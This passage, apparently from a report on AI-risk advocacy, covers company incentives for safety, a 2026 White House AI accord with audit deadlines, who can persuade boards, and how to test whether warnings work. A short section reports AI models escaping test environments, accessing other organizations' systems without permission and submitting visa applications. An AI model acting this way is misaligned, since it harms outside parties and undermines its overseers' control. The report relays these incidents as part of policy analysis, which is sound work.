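| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Saved each year by the safeguard | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Worth $1 billion a year? | No | Yes |

A board that follows its risk register can reject a safeguard worth five times its cost without miscalculating, because the register counts only the company's own losses. This calculation is useless for extinction, since no one would be left to sue the company. The directors would die too, which gives them a personal reason to care, but a risk register doesn't include that.

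Competition makes it even harder for a company to act alone. If five developers each account for a fifth of the danger, a developer that buys the safeguard removes only a tenth of the total. It also has $1 billion a year less to spend than its rivals, and may lose customers to a company that takes less care. For much the same reason, the AI company employees who signed the July letter asked for government help in slowing everyone at once.

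Companies don't always decide by comparing what a safeguard costs with what it saves them. Anthropic and OpenAI set themselves up as public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Founders with enough control can also choose to spend more on safety than the comparison would justify. But when a safeguard would cost a company far more than it saves, a speaker should usually ask the company to support a rule that also binds its competitors.

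Laws can also make companies bear some of the costs that would otherwise fall on others. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, if any reactor has a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others behave. The law also caps what operators pay, so the public would bear the rest of a very large loss.

### How a concern became a commitment

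AI companies made several joint commitments in autumn 2026, after a series of accidents in testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had accessed other organizations' systems without permission.

On September 29, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

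1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and stop it from hacking systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The wording about hacking closely matches the accidents, which suggests that they influenced the text. The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it morally binding. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

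In another accident, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's (2026) *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The incident prompted the first action of the president's AI task force, which told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

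The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
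| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board review is only something the companies "will aim" to do, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Still, the dates make the promises easier to enforce through publicity, because a journalist can ask on January 1 which auditor each company hired. Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, so falsely claiming to have met the deadlines could be expensive.

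A speaker with access to one of these companies could ask what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the findings, and who can delay a release because of them. Who pays the auditor also matters, and the accord leaves AI companies to hire their own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

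### Who can persuade a board

The Gujarat experiment is unusually good evidence that a messenger can change what companies do, though a regulator backed the auditors. No comparable experiment seems to have tested who can persuade a board about AI safety. For most messengers, the only evidence comes from topics other than AI.

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, which could make them credible messengers to business leaders. However, *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2007), a study of the policies that cover directors against lawsuits, concluded from interviews with people in the industry that these insurers did little to monitor how companies were run or to help prevent losses. An insurer's refusal to cover AI might have more influence than its advice, but that is a guess.

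Peers seem to influence boards. In *Agents without Principles?* (1991), Davis studied how a legal defence against hostile takeovers spread among large American companies. Companies adopted it sooner if their directors also sat on the boards of companies that already had it. Similar companies may also choose similar directors, so contact between boards may not fully explain this pattern. A campaigner could still reasonably start with a director who sits on several boards.

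Investors can get companies to disclose more about their risks. *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan, 2021) found that companies disclosed more about climate risks after shareholders filed environmental proposals. But 83% of S&P 500 companies already disclose AI as a risk, so investors who want safer AI would need to ask for something more specific, such as the number of AI incidents at the company.

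The evidence on employees' influence is mostly individual cases. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. Employees have the most influence where they are hard to replace, as AI researchers are. They probably have much less at a company that only buys AI.

Consultants can change how a company works if they stay long enough. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. But on AI, consultants publish many of the surveys that make their services look necessary. KPMG's US chief executive told Lichtenberg that fixing old, insecure computer systems was a "multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026)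 reports that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI earn higher returns from it. Protiviti sells advice to companies, and the causation may also run the other way, because a board has more reason to keep AI on the agenda when its AI projects are going well.

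## Measuring whether a message or a messenger worked

Protiviti's survey doesn't show what caused what, and neither do most claims that a warning about AI worked. To support such a claim, a campaign has to specify what it wanted to change and compare what happened with what would have happened without the warning.

### Seven things a warning can change

| Outcome | How to measure it | Why the next outcome may not follow |
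| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Views, clicks, people who finish a video | People can watch without following the argument |
| Understanding | Questions about what the message claimed | They can follow an argument and think it is wrong |
| Belief | Their estimate of the risk | They can expect a disaster and still worry more about rent |
| Salience | An open question about the country's biggest problem | They can rank AI first and dislike the proposed law |
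| Support for a policy | Approval of a specific measure, with its costs | They can approve and never tell anyone |
| Action | Signatures, donations, calls to a legislator | The legislator can ignore them |
| A changed decision | A vote, a contract, a new testing rule | |

Campaigns tend to report whichever outcome is easiest to count. The number of views of Jacob Coxon's post, for example, doesn't measure how many people understood it or changed their minds. The MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues and the Engagious dial tests recorded what people found compelling or agreeable, an outcome the table doesn't include. The music argument in the AI Impacts surveys showed that people can find a message compelling without being persuaded by it.

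Even a real change of belief may not affect a person's other views. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports survey experiments in which changing one attitude did not necessarily change related ones, among political elites as well as the public.

The best evidence on the step from opinion to action comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had British adults spend about seven minutes discussing a real petition with an AI model. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

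How much a version changed opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it won. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other, though with so few versions the true correlation could be moderate. But giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions and the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A messenger who persuades sceptics may therefore be the wrong choice for getting supporters to act.

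People can also act without changing their beliefs. A company director may order tests of an AI agent because an insurer requires them, and those tests are as useful as ones ordered out of worry about AI risk.

### Three studies without a control group

The simplest way to test a warning is to ask people a question, show them the warning and ask again. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of existential risks, did this with news articles and videos in December 2022. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the same method at a Harvard event. Wilson, who later joined an AI outreach group, had people read for about three minutes and only then asked how the reading had affected their concern.

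| Study | Who took part | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 people in the US and the Netherlands, 50 for each article or video | Average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Harvard event, March 2026 | 89 of about 180 attendees | Average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
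| Wilson's pilot | 100 Americans, including 20 friends and relatives | 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation |

People chose from seven ranges, so the more dramatic-looking 20-point rise in the Harvard median could have come from a few of them crossing a boundary near the middle. Of the 89 people, 61% gave the same answer both times. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper.

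The observatory also counted people whose awareness had increased, meaning they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. Their share ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the article or video. This measure ignores people who ranked AI lower or stopped mentioning it. In the main AI Impacts survey, three people lowered their estimates for every four who raised them, so counting only the rises would have made a small effect look four times as large. People who have just read about AI causing extinction will also find it easy to name AI when asked what might cause extinction.

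### What a control group adds

A control group answers the same questions at the same times but doesn't get the warning. The effect is then:

effect = (change among people who got the warning) − (change among people who did not)

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. They gave 97 people articles about the dangers of AI and 718 people one of four neutral packets about how AI systems work. The table shows the average change in their answers, in points on five-step scales.

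| Question | Warning | Neutral packets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement that people could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |
| Confidence in AI safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |

Agreement with statements of worry about losing control fell slightly among people who read the warning and further in every other group, probably because the statements after the reading were more extreme than those before it. Compared with the neutral packets, the warning raised agreement by 0.15 to 0.61 points, though the lower figure could easily be chance. Hou and colleagues missed this comparison because they tested the warning only against its readers' earlier answers.

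Public opinion can also change during a campaign for other reasons. In surveys reported in Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, the observatory asked people to name possible causes of human extinction before showing them anything. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. ChatGPT had come out just before the first survey and was widely covered in the news by the second. A campaign that ran between those dates could have claimed credit for nearly doubling awareness even if it had no effect.

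The choice of comparison also determines what an experiment can show. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that fictional letters about climate change did no better than a factual report at raising policy support or willingness to donate among 1,654 people. The letters may still have had an effect, since the factual report could have had a similar one.

### The wish to please, and questions about change

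People who have just read a warning can usually guess what the researcher hopes to hear. To account for this in their experiment on science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues gave one comparison group a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. Readers of that story could also guess that the researchers favoured science funding, so a wish to please the researchers should have affected that group too. Another group wrote about an unrelated subject, in case the AI writing tool itself put people in a better mood.

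Wilson's pilot is especially vulnerable because it asked people to judge how their own views had changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that such judgments can be badly wrong. They told Americans about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment, and 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him. They also ran an experiment in which only some people read about the accusation. Reading about it had almost no effect on Democrats, who were unlikely to vote for him anyway. Among Republicans, most of whom said the accusation made no difference, it reduced support by two points on a seven-point scale.

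When asked about change, people had instead said what they thought of Cornish. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, their answers about change pointed in the opposite direction to the experiment's result. Similarly, some of Wilson's 79% may have meant "I'm worried about AI", which could have been true before they read anything.

Graham and Coppock suggest asking people what their view is now, and then what it would have been without the information. The second answer is still a guess, but this works better than asking directly whether the information changed their view. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports that 39% of people said a new variant had made them more concerned about COVID when asked directly, compared with 17% using Graham and Coppock's method.

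### When only willing listeners turn up

Before the Harvard event began, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement. The audience was unusual, so the result can't be applied to people who didn't attend.

The same problem affects success rates, such as ControlAI's, where 48.5% of people signed its statement after a meeting. The invented figures below show how a campaign could get that rate even if its meetings had a much smaller effect.

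| | Already sympathetic | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislators | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Accept a meeting | 90 (60%) | 85 (10%) | 175 |
| Sign after the meeting | 72 (80%) | 13 (15%) | 85 (about 48%) |
| Would have signed after just an email | 63 (70%) | 4 (5%) | 67 (38%) |

The campaign can truthfully report that nearly half of those it met signed. But the meetings produced only about 18 of the 85 signatures, and if the campaign met all 1,000 legislators, about 25% would sign. ControlAI's real figures could be better or worse than these. To find out, it would have to know what similar legislators did without a meeting.

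### How many people a test needs

Randomly assigning people to groups solves most of these problems, provided the groups are big enough. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that a real effect of the expected size would show up in four studies out of five. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

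p₁ is the share who support a policy without the message, and p₂ is the share who support it with the message. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 55%, the middle term is 0.4975 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 1,560.

| Rise in support | People per group | One messenger and a control group | Five messengers and a control group |
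| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 770 | 2,300 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3,100 | 9,400 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 19,600 | 58,800 |

The last column is enough to compare each messenger with no message, but a campaign choosing a spokesperson wants to compare the messengers with each other. Five messengers make ten pairs, so even if all five were equally good, the study would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one false difference. The usual remedy is a stricter significance threshold, 0.5% instead of 5%. Detecting a five-point difference between any two messengers then takes about 2,650 people per group, or 13,000 in total, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 83,000 in total. In the experiments that varied the source, two respectable sources differed by no more than about two points on much longer scales, so it makes sense to plan for small differences.

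In a follow-up study, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news items on 50 people each. Awareness rose among 52% of those who saw an item from The Economist and about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News, and the observatory concluded that reputable sources may work better. But with groups this small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 19 points between the best and worst items, even if all seven worked equally well. The items also differed in content, so even a real gap wouldn't have shown that the source mattered.

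Asking participants for their views before they see the message, as well as after, reduces the number of people a study needs, as long as it also has a control group. If the before and after answers correlate at 0.7, the study needs about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

### How long effects last

Most effects shrink quickly. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people who had discussed a policy five to ten months earlier with either an AI system or a human persuader. The humans included elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

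In a pilot with 4,423 people, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. A survey taken while the chatbot was still doing this found that opinion had moved by 0.17 standard deviations. Nine weeks after it stopped, the effect was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think, but this effect faded even faster, with most of it gone within a week.

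Some effects last at least a month. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people who had discussed a conspiracy theory with a debunking chatbot still scored about three points out of 100 lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later, though that result was barely statistically significant.

The observatory did not follow up its participants, but cited earlier research in which about half of an effect tends to persist. The newer results suggest that this estimate is optimistic for a single conversation or article. Fading matters less when a campaign needs an immediate action, such as a legislator signing a statement after a briefing, because the signature remains even if the worry wears off.

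Follow-up studies can also mislead. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether help with fact-checking made people better at recognising false claims a week later. People in the United States seemed to improve, but only because they had already seen some of the claims. Effects also become much harder to detect as they fade. If a five-point rise shrinks to 14% of its size, as the AI's effect did, 0.7 points remain, and detecting that would take about 80,000 people per group.

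### A proper test of two messengers

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether Republican voters respond better to a warning about loss of control from university AI scientists or from retired military officers. It could run the study like this:

1. Publish the plan in advance and name one main outcome, such as support for a bill that requires outside testing of AI systems. The question should mention what the bill would cost.
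2. Ask people about the bill a week before they see anything, among questions on other subjects, so that they are less likely to guess the purpose.
3. Randomly show each person a scientist's warning, an officer's warning in the same words, or a video of the same length about something else.
4. Film at least six scientists and six officers. With one of each, the study might only find that one person is a better speaker.
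5. Afterwards, test whether people understood the warning, then ask how likely they think the danger is, what they consider the country's biggest problem and whether they support the bill. Offer them the chance to write to their representative, and count the messages they send.
6. Go back to everyone a month later, including the control group, with some new questions.

With three groups and a correction for the three comparisons, detecting a five-point difference takes about 2,080 people per group. Adjusting for people's answers to the earlier survey could cut that to about 1,060 per group, or 3,200 in all, if the correlation between the two surveys is 0.7. The campaign should recruit more, since some people won't come back for the second survey. Because the participants are paid to watch, the campaign should also test the winner in real advertisements, running them in randomly chosen districts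 and counting calls to legislators' offices.

### When the audience is a few hundred legislators

A parliament has too few members for groups of 1,060. With 400 legislators split into two equal groups, a study has 80% power only if the share who sign a statement rises from, for example, 5% to about 13%. If half would sign anyway, the share has to rise to about 64%. Splitting the 400 among five messengers would leave 80 in each group, and the difference would then have to be about 21 points. The campaign should therefore compare at most two messengers.

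An organization can randomly choose which legislators to invite to a meeting, then compare everyone it invited, including those who declined, with everyone it didn't. This prevents differences between legislators who are willing to meet and those who aren't from distorting the result. Suppose 30% of those invited accept, and the share who sign is 3 percentage points higher in the invited group. If the invitation alone changed nothing, meeting raised the chance of signing by an average of about 10 points among those who accepted (3 ÷ 0.30). However, detecting a rise in signing from 5% to 8% takes more than 1,000 legislators per group.

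Randomizing after legislators accept is more practical. The campaign invites everyone to a briefing, pairs those who accept by party and past statements on AI, and tosses a coin to decide who in each pair meets the scientist and who meets the officer. To measure the effect of the briefing itself, the campaign can brief a random half of them in the spring and the rest in the autumn, and compare the two halves in the summer. The results apply only to legislators willing to attend, but they are the only ones a campaign can brief.

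A campaign can also measure each legislator's response more than once, as in Zelizer's experiment. It could have the scientist present two AI bills, chosen at random, and the officer two others. Comparing each legislator's responses to the two speakers removes differences in party and temperament. But what legislators hear from one speaker may affect how they respond to the other. Legislators also talk to each other, so those who share an office should meet the same speaker.

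The main outcome should come from the public record, such as signatures, sponsorship of bills and questions to ministers. Legislators can easily give a polite answer in a survey, but they are less likely to act on the record just to be polite. Public records also cover every legislator in the study, so nobody is lost to follow-up. The speakers should be who they say they are and believe what they say, because a legislator who discovers a trick may refuse the next briefing from anyone.

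One legislature will probably still be too small to settle the question, but campaigns in ten American states could agree on one plan beforehand and combine their results. If each state supplied 150 willing legislators, the two groups would have 750 members each, enough to detect a difference between 50% and about 57%.
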